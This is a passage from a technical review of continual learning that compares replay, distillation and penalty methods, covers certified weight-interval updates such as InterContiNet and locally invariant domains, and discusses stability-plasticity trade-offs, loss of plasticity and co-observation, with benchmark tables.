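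A buffer can take up far more space than a model. Vahedifar and Zhang's image network takes up 45 megabytes. The 20,000 photographs they let replay methods store from their largest dataset would take up about 3 gigabytes uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels, or 67 times as much. Storage is hardly a concern for the malware detector, because 200 lists of yes-or-no features fit in well under a megabyte.

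Privacy is often a stronger reason than storage space not to keep old examples. A hospital may have permission to train on patients' scans but not to keep them for future updates. Vahedifar and Zhang mention European data protection law as a reason to avoid buffers. LwF and EWC don't require the developer to store the scans, but the developer still keeps a model trained on them.

A developer who has reviewed a classifier's decisions may already have a suitable buffer. If the reviewed images are on file, the developer can use some for training, storing the approved model's scores with each image as in DER++, and keep the rest for the final test.

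### Replay against methods that store nothing

Researchers have long found replay more accurate than weight penalties, especially when new classes are added to old ones. Recent results only partly support this, and replay's advantage depends on the size of the buffer and the rest of the method.

With very small buffers, replay can do worse than methods that store no images. Bhat and colleagues tested replay on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten class-incremental tasks, with a buffer of 200 images, one per class. Plain replay reached 8.6% accuracy, DER++ 11.0%, and the best replay method in the comparison, which also keeps two extra copies of the network, 23.5%. LwF reached 27.4% without stored images, but that figure comes from another paper, so the training conditions may differ. Bhat and colleagues' own method, which reserves weights for each task, reached 32.3% without a buffer.

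Vahedifar and Zhang report a larger comparison, on 1,000 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks. Replay methods could store 20,000 images in the class-incremental test and 200 in the task-incremental test. The table gives final average accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Stores old images | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | No | 7.5% | 36.5% |
| SI | No | 9.7% | 39.8% |
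| LwF | No | 11.2% | 42.6% |
| NFL+ | No | 38.4% | 51.4% |
| iCaRL | Yes | 12.5% | 55.1% |
| DER++ | Yes | 14.2% | 55.8% |
| MEMO | Yes | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| DyTox | Yes | 40.2% | 59.4% |

Vahedifar and Zhang's own method, NFL+, builds on distillation. It first trains only the output layer for the new classes, so that the layer's random starting values don't disturb the rest of the network. It then freezes that layer and adapts the rest while matching the old outputs. Finally, it trains everything together, with targets from both the original model and the intermediate one. A small extra network helps preserve the old features and corrects a bias towards new classes. In the class-incremental test, NFL+ came within two points of DyTox, the best replay method, whose network grows with the tasks.

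In that test, iCaRL and DER++ beat LwF by only one to three points, less than the standard deviation of any of the three methods. With task labels, every replay method beat EWC, SI and LwF by at least 12 points. This advantage is surprisingly large for a buffer of 200 images, which can't hold one image per class.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. For SI on 50 tasks with task labels, the paper reports a final average accuracy of 24.6% and a mean drop of 78.9 points. On the usual definitions, these figures imply that the network's average accuracy just after learning each task was above 100%. The results are therefore weak evidence for the exact size of replay's advantage.

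In the malware tests, where the data change gradually and the classes stay the same, distillation did better than replay with a small buffer. LwF had a lower malware NFR than replay on both datasets, in both modes, although its recall on current and future Tesseract malware was three points lower. Adding replay to LwF removed that disadvantage, so a developer who can store a few old examples has good reason to use both.

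Pretrained networks may further reduce the need for a buffer. Vahedifar and Zhang also tested a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of photographs, and trained only small additions to its weights. On CIFAR-100, in ten class-incremental tasks, a version of EWC reached 87.9% accuracy with 4.5 points of forgetting, and their own method reached 90.8% with 1.9 points. Neither method stored any images. However, the comparison included no replay method and no flip rates.

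## Updates with a proved limit on forgetting

Penalties, distillation and replay have no proved limit on forgetting, and Gaurav's threshold is based only on an estimate. A few methods define a region of weight space and prove that old performance stays above a chosen level everywhere inside it. Training can then move the weights freely as long as they stay in that region.

### A box of safe weights

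A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) gives the input (1, 2) a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and a positive score means class A. If each weight may move by at most r, the lowest possible score is

(1 − r) × 1 + (1 − r) × 2 = 3 − 3r.

If r is below 1, the label does not change, regardless of the new data or how training reaches the new weights. The calculation is exact, whereas Gaurav's penalties rely on first-order estimates.

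Protecting more inputs makes the box smaller. The input (2, −1) has a score of 1, and its lowest possible score is 2(1 − r) − (1 + r) = 1 − 3r, so keeping both labels requires r below 1/3. The intervals can have different widths. At r = 0.3, the second input's lowest score is 0.1. Letting the first weight move by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.5 gives the same lowest score and a rectangle with 11% more area.

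The box contains only some of the weights that would work. For example, the weights (3, 3) classify both inputs correctly but lie far outside it. Boxes are useful because the overlap of two boxes is another box, which a computer can easily find by comparing the ends of the intervals. The full region of weights that suit a task can have any shape, and finding weights that suit every task is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

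In a network with several layers, interval bound propagation serves the same purpose. Layer by layer, it uses the lowest and highest possible values of every input to compute the lowest and highest values of the outputs. If the correct class's lowest final score is still above every other class's highest, no weights in the box can reverse the decision.

There may be no weights that produce this worst case. Suppose a hidden signal h can lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the correct class scores 2h while the other class scores h. The correct class wins for every h in that range, but the interval method compares the lowest value of 2h (1) with the highest value of h (1.5), so it can't confirm the decision. Intervals discard the dependencies between signals, and the bounds loosen as the calculation passes through more layers. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses intervals to remove concepts from trained models,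 calls this the wrapping effect.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduces InterContiNet, a continual learning method built on such boxes. InterContiNet gives every weight a centre and a radius and trains on each task in two phases. The first adjusts the centres with the ordinary loss. The second keeps the centres fixed and shrinks the intervals, which start wide, until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

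In one experiment on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the network was 95.3% accurate after the first task. With the fraction set to 95%, accuracy on that task should never fall below 0.95 × 95.3% = 90.5% during later training, even in the temporary dip at the start of a new task.

On the next task, each weight's new interval has to fit inside its old one. If a weight's old interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the new task moves its centre to 1.4, the new radius can be at most 0.1, so the interval's width shrinks from 1 to at most 0.2.

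Wołczyk and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of two classes each. They used AlexNet for CIFAR-10 and a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for MNIST. The table gives the final average accuracy (%) over five runs for the three settings.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, domain | CIFAR-10, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 15.6 |
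| EWC | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 11.8 |
| LwF | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 93.0 | 77.0 | 13.9 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 19.1 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 82.7 |

InterContiNet does about as well as EWC or better, so hard limits on the weights didn't reduce accuracy more than EWC's penalty did here. LwF, which matches outputs instead of restricting weights, is ahead in four of the six columns, by 20 points in one.

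The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about guaranteed updates, however, because the fraction there was only 0.1. If the network learns a two-class task to 90% accuracy, the guaranteed minimum is 9%, while guessing would give 50%. On MNIST the fraction was 0.8 or 0.9, which makes the guarantee somewhat meaningful. In practice, accuracy stayed far above the guaranteed minimum. With a fraction of 0.05 on FashionMNIST, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout.

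The guarantee also applies only to the training images. The worst-case accuracy is an estimate, because the rule for when to stop shrinking uses running averages over the last few batches. The method can't handle ordinary batch-normalisation layers, because nobody can bound how their running averages will change. Batch-normalisation averages caused the failure when Esaki and colleagues updated a classifier with one truck picture. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest freezing these averages after the first task.

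### Locally invariant domains

InterContiNet looks for some region that meets the target. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one, and they separate the region from the training method. Let φ measure failure on one example, let θ be the approved weights, and let M be any mechanism that turns new data D′ into a change in the weights. The mechanism is δ-safe if

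for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the old task's distribution. In the experiments, φ is based on accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means that the updated model must still get at least 90% of old inputs right. "Every D′" includes data that an attacker has chosen. It also includes no data at all, so the approved model has to meet the limit to begin with. Changing nothing is then always δ-safe, so the practical problem is to leave as much room for learning as possible.

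A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight space that contains θ and in which every point has an average failure of at most δ. Once the developer has such a domain, they can make any update safe by projecting the new weights onto it. If the domain is a box, projection moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. In the two-weight example, the intervals could be 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.5 to 1.5. If training produces the weights (0.4, 1.3), the input (2, −1) gets a score of −0.5 and its label changes. Projection changes the weights to (0.8, 1.3), which raises the score to 0.3.

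The projection works with any training algorithm, and checking an update only requires comparing each weight with its interval. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a model with its domain, so that customers could retrain the model without losing the behaviour the company had certified.

If one domain contains another, the best result on the new task within the larger one is at least as good. This is the reason for seeking the largest domain T. The search maximises

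size(T) + μ(δ − worst-case failure),

where the multiplier μ rises while the worst case exceeds δ and falls when there is room to spare. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no gradient to follow, so it uses the average probability of the correct class instead. Afterwards, a separate calculation certifies the finished domain on actual accuracy. A search that goes badly can therefore produce a useless domain, but this last check prevents it from passing off an unsafe one as safe.

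The largest domain is not always the best one for learning the next task. In one search of 1,000 steps, the domain was still growing at the end, but the domains that allowed the best learning on the second task had appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suspect that the later steps mostly widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stay almost frozen. They therefore save the domain at regular points during the search and later pick the saved domain that is closest to the proposed weights, or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

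### Choosing a useful shape

The importance measures behind EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI) can help the developer choose which weights to freeze. They are unreliable as limits on forgetting, but the certificate doesn't depend on them, so a bad estimate can only reduce new learning. The developer can freeze the weights that matter most to the old task and search for a domain over the rest. If a few examples of the next task are already available (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call these "look-ahead" examples), the developer can instead freeze the weights that matter least to that task.

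They compared the options on class-incremental MNIST over 15 runs. These are the results with SI as the importance measure, and the Fisher information gave nearly the same figures:

| How the developer chooses the frozen weights | Share frozen | Accuracy on the second task (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No frozen weights | 0% | 20% |
| Most important to the old task | 5% | 39% (24) |
| Most important to the old task | 50% | 14% (11) |
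| Least important to the next task | 50% | 37% (22) |
| Least important to the next task | 82.5% | 73% (18) |
| Least important to the next task | 95% | 7% (14) |

Without look-ahead examples, the certified network barely learned the second task, and the standard deviations are so large that a single update could turn out much better or worse than the average. Adding look-ahead examples made the method usable. A manufacturer can collect them in advance if it plans to add a particular disease or language, but not for a change it didn't anticipate, such as a new stop sign design.

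Preparing the classifier before approval also helps. A network trained on only two digits tends to assign any image to one of them very confidently, so its weights have to change a lot before it can predict a new class. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a term to the first task's loss that discourages confident predictions on random noise. It would be too late to do this for a classifier that has already passed its safety check.

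### From a sample to the old distribution

The definition concerns all inputs from the old distribution, but the developer can test only a sample. When the measure of failure lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety margin. With N random images and confidence 1 − β,

true worst-case failure ≤ worst-case failure on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.2 points for 10,000. Certifying 90% accuracy with 1,000 images therefore requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9% on those images. InterContiNet does not apply this margin.

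The inequality applies only if the images did not influence the choice of domain. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but the algorithm in their appendix uses the same sample for training and for the domain search. Saving several domains widens the margin, because all their certificates have to hold at once. With 1,000 images, it grows from 3.9 points for one domain to 5.1 for ten.

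### Several tasks, one shrinking region

After each task, the developer computes a domain for it and keeps only the overlap with the earlier domains. If a weight may lie between 0.8 and 1.2 for task 1 and between 1.1 and 1.5 for task 2, it has to stay between 1.1 and 1.2 from then on. The overlap always contains the current weights, but it can never grow. If every task halved the width of an interval, 0.1% of the original width would remain after ten tasks.

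Certificates over inputs are easier to combine than certificates over weights, where each additional requirement shrinks the set of allowed weights. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies a property of one fixed model over regions of inputs. If the property holds on each of two regions, they can be combined into a larger certified region without a new proof.

Wołczyk and colleagues found that the region doesn't necessarily shrink to nothing. At the end of a sequence of 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, InterContiNet could still learn new classes, with accuracy similar to that of other methods that restrict weights. But they used a fraction of 0.05 there, so the guarantee was again very weak.

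With stored examples, the developer can compute one new domain around the current weights that meets the limits for all the old tasks, instead of taking the overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this whenever accuracy on a new task fell short of a target, using 200 stored images per task. A sample that small needs a safety margin of 8.7 points at 95% confidence.

### Certified and actual accuracy

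Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on MNIST over 100 runs, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. In the domain-incremental setting, its average accuracy was comparable to that of EWC and LwF, and it retained the first task better. InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed, which severely limited its network's ability to learn. With 15,000 stored images, a quarter of the MNIST training set, the new method beat A-GEM in the class-incremental setting.

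The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-18, but only the classifier on top of it was updated and certified after the first task. In the domain-incremental setting, the certified method had consistently higher average accuracy than the uncertified methods. Its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved. A developer who can test an update on old images may therefore find that an EWC update performs better than the certified minimum, but would have to repeat the test for every update.

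In the experiments on text, a linear layer classified comments as hateful or harmless, using representations from one of five large language models whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers trained the layer on one dataset and updated it on five others. The certificate covered macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. This is sensible because if a tenth of the comments were hateful, a model that labelled every comment harmless would have 90% accuracy but only 50% macro-accuracy. The certified minimum was often high enough to be useful, though securing it sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset.

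The uncertified baseline in that comparison was EWC with a single language model, so where certified updates with another model did better, the reason may be that model's better representations. In a similar test on sentiment analysis in eight languages, certified updates with several of the models performed about as well as the EWC baseline, and occasionally better.

Certification slowed training, but not prohibitively. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds on average with certification, compared with 15 or 16 seconds for plain training, EWC and LwF, and 70 seconds for InterContiNet. The search for the domain took 13 of the 43 seconds, about half of the extra time over plain training.

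None of these tests certified changes throughout a large network. The effects of small changes in early layers pass through every later layer, and the interval bounds loosen along the way, so the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen. Certifying only a final linear layer avoids this problem, because each class has its own weights and the worst score for any one image can be computed exactly.

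Even then, the certified minimum is somewhat loose, because the method assumes the worst weights for each image separately. Suppose a weight can move by up to 1.5 in either direction, and one image becomes wrong if the weight falls by more than 1, while another becomes wrong if it rises by more than 1. The two images can never be wrong together, so accuracy on the pair can't fall below 50%, but the certified minimum is zero.

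### Flips within the limit

A certificate on average accuracy still allows individual decisions to change. Suppose a classifier is 97% accurate and has a certified minimum of 90%. An update could correct all the old errors and introduce new ones on 10% of inputs, which would be 100 negative flips among 1,000 reviewed decisions. Average accuracy could also stay above the minimum while the classifier fails completely on a rare class, such as stop signs.

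The developer can choose a stricter measure of failure. A separate limit for stop signs would protect that class if there are enough stop sign images for a useful sample. For the car that brakes only when the probability of "stop" exceeds 0.95, φ could count a probability of 0.95 or less on a real stop sign as a failure. For the medical imaging system, φ could count missed cancers, and the certificate would then apply to sensitivity. Each additional limit makes the domain smaller.

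In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the average with a condition that must hold in every listed case. They work on reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions, and test their method in small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where a wrong step can land the agent in a hole in the ice. They list the safe actions for every state where at least one action could lead directly to an unsafe state. They then compute a box of weights within which the network's preferred action in each of these states is always on the list, and project the weights onto this box at every later training step.

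In tests by Anisimov and colleagues, networks updated with EWC lost safe behaviour on the original task, while the certified ones provably kept it. They explain that a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh EWC's penalty but can't move the weights outside the certified box. The guarantee depends on a complete list of dangerous states and safe actions, which is possible in a small grid but much harder on a road.

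The same idea could protect a classifier's reviewed decisions. The developer would require the correct class to win on each of the 850 images that the old model got right, which would rule out negative flips on those images. But the least certain decision would then limit the size of the whole box. In the two-weight example, an input whose absolute values add up to 3 and whose score is only 0.03 would keep r below 0.01. The developer could leave such borderline decisions out of the requirement and have experts review them again after the update.

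Even a condition that holds for every listed image proves nothing about other images. These certificates also don't cover accuracy on the new task or behaviour on inputs unlike the old ones, because the definition averages only over the old distribution.

### Other routes to a guarantee

Two later methods change what the guarantee restricts. One, *InTAct* (2025), records the range of each neuron's signals on earlier tasks and keeps each layer's response the same within those ranges. Working layer by layer avoids the very loose bounds that come from passing intervals through the whole network, but the protection applies only while signals stay within the recorded ranges.

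*In-Cell Learning* (2026) concerns language models released as compact files with 4-bit weights. It considers the loss of certification, rather than computing time, the main drawback of updating a deployed model, because every test report and sign-off refers to one particular file. Its training method provably keeps the weights within a set of values that all correspond to the same released file. The proof covers only the file, and most other steps in the paper's argument, including how much the model learns and forgets, rely on measurements.

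*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* derives a different kind of bound, an upper limit on expected forgetting based on the number of examples, the length of training and the learning rates. Theoretical results like this help explain which training procedures cause less forgetting on average, but they don't provide the guarantee for an individual trained model that a developer needs before releasing it.

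## What stability costs in new learning

Certified boxes and penalties both leave the network less freedom to fit the new task. With a penalty, λ sets how much less.

### Accuracy as λ rises

Gaurav plotted the effect for two tasks of similar EMNIST, his sequence of look-alike digits and letters. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10,000, absolute penalties kept more of the old behaviour than squared ones at the same λ. Average accuracy over both tasks peaked at a different λ for each of EWC, DM-L1 and DM-L2. Gaurav also held EWC's λ at 1 and froze a growing share of the weights. As he froze more of them, accuracy rose on task 1 and fell on task 2.

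The one-weight model reproduces this pattern. Let the old task's loss be ½θ² and the new task's ½(θ − 1)², and give the weight an importance of 1. With a squared penalty, the weight settles at 1/(1 + λ):

| λ | Weight | Old loss | New loss | Sum | 5 × old loss + new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.014 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.417 |
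| 20 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.459 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The unweighted sum of old and new loss is lowest at λ = 1. In this model, the best λ always equals the harm of old loss relative to new loss, so if old loss is five times as harmful, the best λ is 5. Tuning for average accuracy over two tasks weights the two losses equally, so the resulting λ is too low for a developer who considers an error on an approved decision worse than a missed chance to learn.

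The best λ also depends on the shape of the penalty. An absolute penalty leaves the weight at 1 − λ, so the sum is lowest at λ = 0.5 and the weighted sum is lowest at λ = 0.83. A developer who tried values a factor of ten apart could skip from 0.1, which barely restrains the weight, to 1, which freezes it. Real networks respond more gradually because their weights differ in importance.

Even a developer who prioritizes safety usually has a reason not to freeze everything. Lowering λ from a very large value to 20 reduces the new loss by 0.046 and raises the old loss by only 0.001, because the old loss is nearly flat around its minimum. But even a small rise in average loss can reverse some decisions, so a limit on negative flips is a better basis for choosing λ than the peak in average accuracy.

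### Features that barely improve

In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), Kim and Han measured how much the feature extractor learns after the first task under several published methods. The feature extractor is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers for the output layer to classify. They trained ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then added the other 500 in five steps, storing 20 images of each old class. After each step, they froze a copy of the feature extractor and trained a new output layer for it on the full data for all 1,000 classes. The resulting accuracy shows how useful the features are, even if the method's own output layer is poor.

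| Method | Features after 500 classes | Features after 1,000 classes | Method's own final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training with stored images | 60.4% | 52.2% | 31.5% |
| iCaRL | 61.8% | 53.9% | 17.2% |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | 41.0% |
| SSIL | 62.5% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| AANet | 62.5% | 62.8% | 43.3% |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 59.0% |
| Expandable network | 60.0% | 66.9% | 63.8% |
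| Partly expandable network | 60.0% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| Joint training | 60.4% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

LUCIR, SSIL, POD, AANet and AFC use distillation or related constraints to keep the new network close to the old one. Their features improved by at most one point over the second 500 classes, while joint training gained more than ten. Even with an ideal output layer, the five methods would finish seven or eight points below joint training.

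Kim and Han then froze the feature extractor after the first 500 classes and trained only the output weights for each new group. This needed no stored images and took about ten passes through the data per step, compared with 90 to 120 usually for the other methods. Final accuracy was 60.5%, higher than any method in the table except the expandable networks and joint training. A method can therefore do well on final accuracy, the usual measure, without learning any new features. This is partly good news for a developer who wants a formal certificate, because a network with only a trainable last layer is much easier to certify and was at least as accurate here as most of the alternatives.

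The first 500 classes had already given the network good general features, which Kim and Han accept may explain some of the lack of progress. But the expandable networks started from the same classes and still improved by seven to eight points. Recent methods often limit feature learning on purpose. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) write in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that methods that use large pretrained networks often freeze the features or adjust them only slightly.

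### Stability in ordinary training settings

A network can have a strong stability bias without any penalty. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, trained a small network on five shuffled versions of MNIST. They used dropout and multiplied the learning rate by 0.8 after each task. The table gives accuracy on every task at the end of the sequence:

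| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Dropout and falling learning rate | 88.2% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Joint | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |

Compared with plain training, these settings gained 27.6 points on the oldest task and lost 2.5 on the newest. The comparison with EWC is less informative. The EWC figures came from an earlier paper and average 80.6%, but EWC averaged 93.9% in Gaurav's own test on five shuffled tasks.

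The researchers also counted how often each unit in the first layer was active. With dropout, many units were active for some tasks and idle for others, and the pattern for task 1 was much the same after task 5. Fewer units remained free as more tasks were learned, which suggests that later tasks would become harder to learn.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, explain the effect of such settings through the shape of the old loss. Near the old solution,

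rise in old loss ≤ ½ × largest curvature × (distance moved)².

Forgetting should therefore be lower if the first task ends in a flatter minimum or if the second task moves the weights less. An experiment on two shuffled-digit tasks tested both predictions. The "stable" settings were dropout, batches of 16 images and a learning rate that fell between tasks. The "plastic" settings were no dropout, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate.

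| Task 1 | Task 2 | Forgetting | Largest curvature | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 | 2.19 | 73 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 | 2.21 | 174 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 | 7.72 | 75 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 | 7.73 | 178 |

When task 2 used the plastic settings, the weights moved about equally far whether or not task 1 had used them too, but forgetting was four times as high when it had. So most of the protection came from the first round of training and didn't require restricting the update. A developer can prepare a classifier this way only before its safety check. The limit given by the formula is too loose to be useful. For the first row, it lets the loss on task 1 rise by almost 6,000, while a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

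The cost in new learning becomes clearer over 20 tasks. Adding forgetting back to final accuracy gives the approximate peak that the network reached on a typical task:

| Sequence | Plain: final | Plain: peak | Stable: final | Stable: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44% | 95% | 80% | 89% |
| Rotated MNIST | 46% | 96% | 71% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 70% | 60% | 68% |

On rotated digits, the stable settings lowered peak accuracy by about 15 points. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to about 0.0014 by the last task, and the network saw each task's images only once, so it probably had too little opportunity to learn the later tasks. When Mirzadeh and colleagues applied similar settings to EWC on this sequence, final accuracy rose from 48.5% to 61.4%. Two classifiers trained using EWC with the same λ can therefore have very different stability biases if their learning rates, batch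 sizes or dropout differ.

### When the network itself learns less well

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn, even without a penalty, an effect called loss of plasticity. Hess and colleagues credit a 2024 *Nature* study by Dohare and colleagues with helping to establish it as a problem separate from forgetting. Lowering λ doesn't help because λ doesn't cause this loss.

Hess and colleagues measured it by dividing a dataset at random into four equal chunks. They trained one network in stages, adding a chunk each time and keeping the earlier ones, and another on all the data from the start. Neither had a stability penalty. They compared the two networks' features by training a new output layer for each, as Kim and Han had done. On CIFAR-100, the staged network reached 74.3% accuracy and the other 75.2%. The gap was much larger, 62.6% against 69.4%, for I-JEPA, a method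 that learns from unlabelled images by predicting the features of hidden regions.

These gaps may overstate the loss of plasticity. In the CIFAR-100 test, both networks trained for about the same total number of steps, so the network trained in stages spent only a quarter of its steps on the full dataset. Images in the last chunk had much less influence on it than on the other network.

One remedy moves the weights part of the way back to their random starting values before new data arrives. The method, called shrink and perturb, replaces θ with

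(1 − a)θ + aθ₀,

where θ₀ is the random start. A stability penalty pulls in the opposite direction, towards the trained weights. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, compared this method with several others on image tasks where all the old data stayed available. The best value of a was 0.8 in all eight of their settings, which was also the highest value they tried. Undoing four fifths of the earlier movement thus worked better than undoing less of it. Other remedies reset only the units that are inactive or contribute least.

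Their own method, FIRE, changes each weight matrix W as little as possible while giving it orthonormal columns, meaning columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. The solution is

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

For example, if a layer multiplies one signal by 3 and another by 0.1, the new layer multiplies both by 1, before a rescaling for the layer's size. Han and colleagues prove that a matrix close to this form limits how sharply the loss can curve and how unevenly active the units can be. Sharp curvature and uneven activity are both linked to loss of plasticity.

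In one test of FIRE, networks trained on a tenth of the data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it for 100. FIRE gave the best accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with VGG-16, an older image network, on Tiny ImageNet. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a method called DASH did better. When data arrived in ten stages, DASH and complete resets caused a sharp drop in accuracy each time, while FIRE caused little or none. FIRE took 0.06 seconds and 55 megabytes of memory to reset VGG-16, compared with 69 seconds and 2,834 megabytes for DASH.

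FIRE is a poor fit for a classifier whose decisions people have approved. It keeps the weights close to their old values, which doesn't guarantee similar predictions, and in the example it makes one signal ten times as strong. Han and colleagues tested it only with access to past data, and they report accuracy but not negative flips. A developer who has all the old data and can carry out a full review could use FIRE as an alternative to retraining from random weights.

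Two comparisons help to separate the penalty's effect on new learning from loss of plasticity. Suppose a penalised update reaches 80% on the new task, an unpenalised copy of the old model reaches 88%, and a new network trained on the same data reaches 90%. The penalty then accounts for eight points of lost accuracy, and loss of plasticity for at least two. The true loss of plasticity may be larger, because the old model's existing features should have helped it learn the new task. De Lange and colleagues' procedure for choosing λ uses only the unpenalised copy as its reference, so it can't detect a loss of plasticity.

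### Whether the trade-off is forced

New learning doesn't have to harm old decisions. In Kim and Han's experiment, jointly trained features worked better for the first 500 classes as training included more of the other classes. The same network had enough capacity for old and new classes, so the conflict between them came from how it learned them.

Extra capacity can reduce the conflict. The expandable network in Kim and Han's table adds a new feature extractor at every step and freezes the earlier ones, and its output layer uses the features from all of them. (The method is called dynamically expandable representations, or DER, and is unrelated to dark experience replay, which has the same abbreviation.) After five steps, each prediction takes six times as much computation as at the start. Kim and Han noticed that the early layers change little even in plain training, so they shared those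 layers and duplicated only the later ones. This reduced computation by about 65% and improved the features by another 1.5 points. Although the old features stay fixed, retraining the output layer can still change approved decisions.

Kim and Han ask whether a network can balance stability and plasticity well without adding weights. They cite a 2021 proof by Raghavan and Balaprakash that a stable equilibrium can exist between forgetting and generalisation. Methods that learn few new features may already have reached such an equilibrium, but with poor accuracy. A developer can't work out which λ leads to a good equilibrium just from knowing that one exists.

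The one-weight model gives a rough idea of how λ should change over a sequence. If all tasks count equally and their losses have the same curvature, the best weight is the average of the values they prefer. After k − 1 tasks, a penalty centred on the current average gives the correct new average if

λ = k − 1.

The penalty λ should therefore grow from 1 on the second task to 9 on the tenth, and the tenth task should move the weight only a tenth of the way to its preferred value. Some decline in plasticity is the right response to accumulated evidence. If λ stayed at 1, each update would halve the first task's influence, leaving it with 0.2% after nine more tasks instead of the 10% it would have if all tasks counted equally. A developer who wants the approved version to count as much as ten tasks would start at λ = 10 and add 1 after each update. After nine updates, that version would still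 have 53% of the influence.

### Tasks that the network never sees together

Hess and colleagues argue that a continual learning method with no forgetting and full plasticity might still not match joint training, although research in the field usually assumes it would. A network tends to learn the simplest features that solve its current task, and may miss others that would help only in combination with later data. Perfect retention can't recover features the network never learned. Hess and colleagues call the benefit of training on data together co-observation.

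The first demonstration used handwritten digits. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, then small digits from large ones on noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even on noisy images. Joint training did better than a combination of saved networks that had kept everything from both tasks, so training on both tasks together had helped the network apply what it learned about noise to telling odd from even.

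The main experiments used the same random chunks as the plasticity test. To rule out forgetting, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the feature extractor after each chunk and trained one output layer on the features from all four copies. The table shows percentage accuracy. ImageNet-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes. Barlow Twins, like I-JEPA, learns without labels.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
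|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk after another | 64.6 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, with all copies saved | 70.4 | 80.6 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| All data so far, in stages | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 62.6 |
| All data from the start | 75.2 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 |

Even without forgetting, the saved copies scored two to four points below the staged network. Compressing their combined features to the size of a single network's made almost no difference on the first two tests. The gap also remained when the researchers divided ImageNet-100 into 8 or 12 chunks. Copies from networks trained with LwF did no better, which counts against the objection that the copies had poor features because of forgetting during training.

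The evidence that separate training hurts performance is strong at this scale, but the explanation is less certain. The chunks were random samples of the same data, so they contained no distinct tasks to connect. Each stage of separate training used only a quarter of the images, and a network that trains on fewer images at a time generally overfits more. The gap could therefore largely reflect the ordinary advantage of a bigger training set. Hess and colleagues don't claim that the effect is as large as catastrophic forgetting, and they leave open whether it persists in much larger models.

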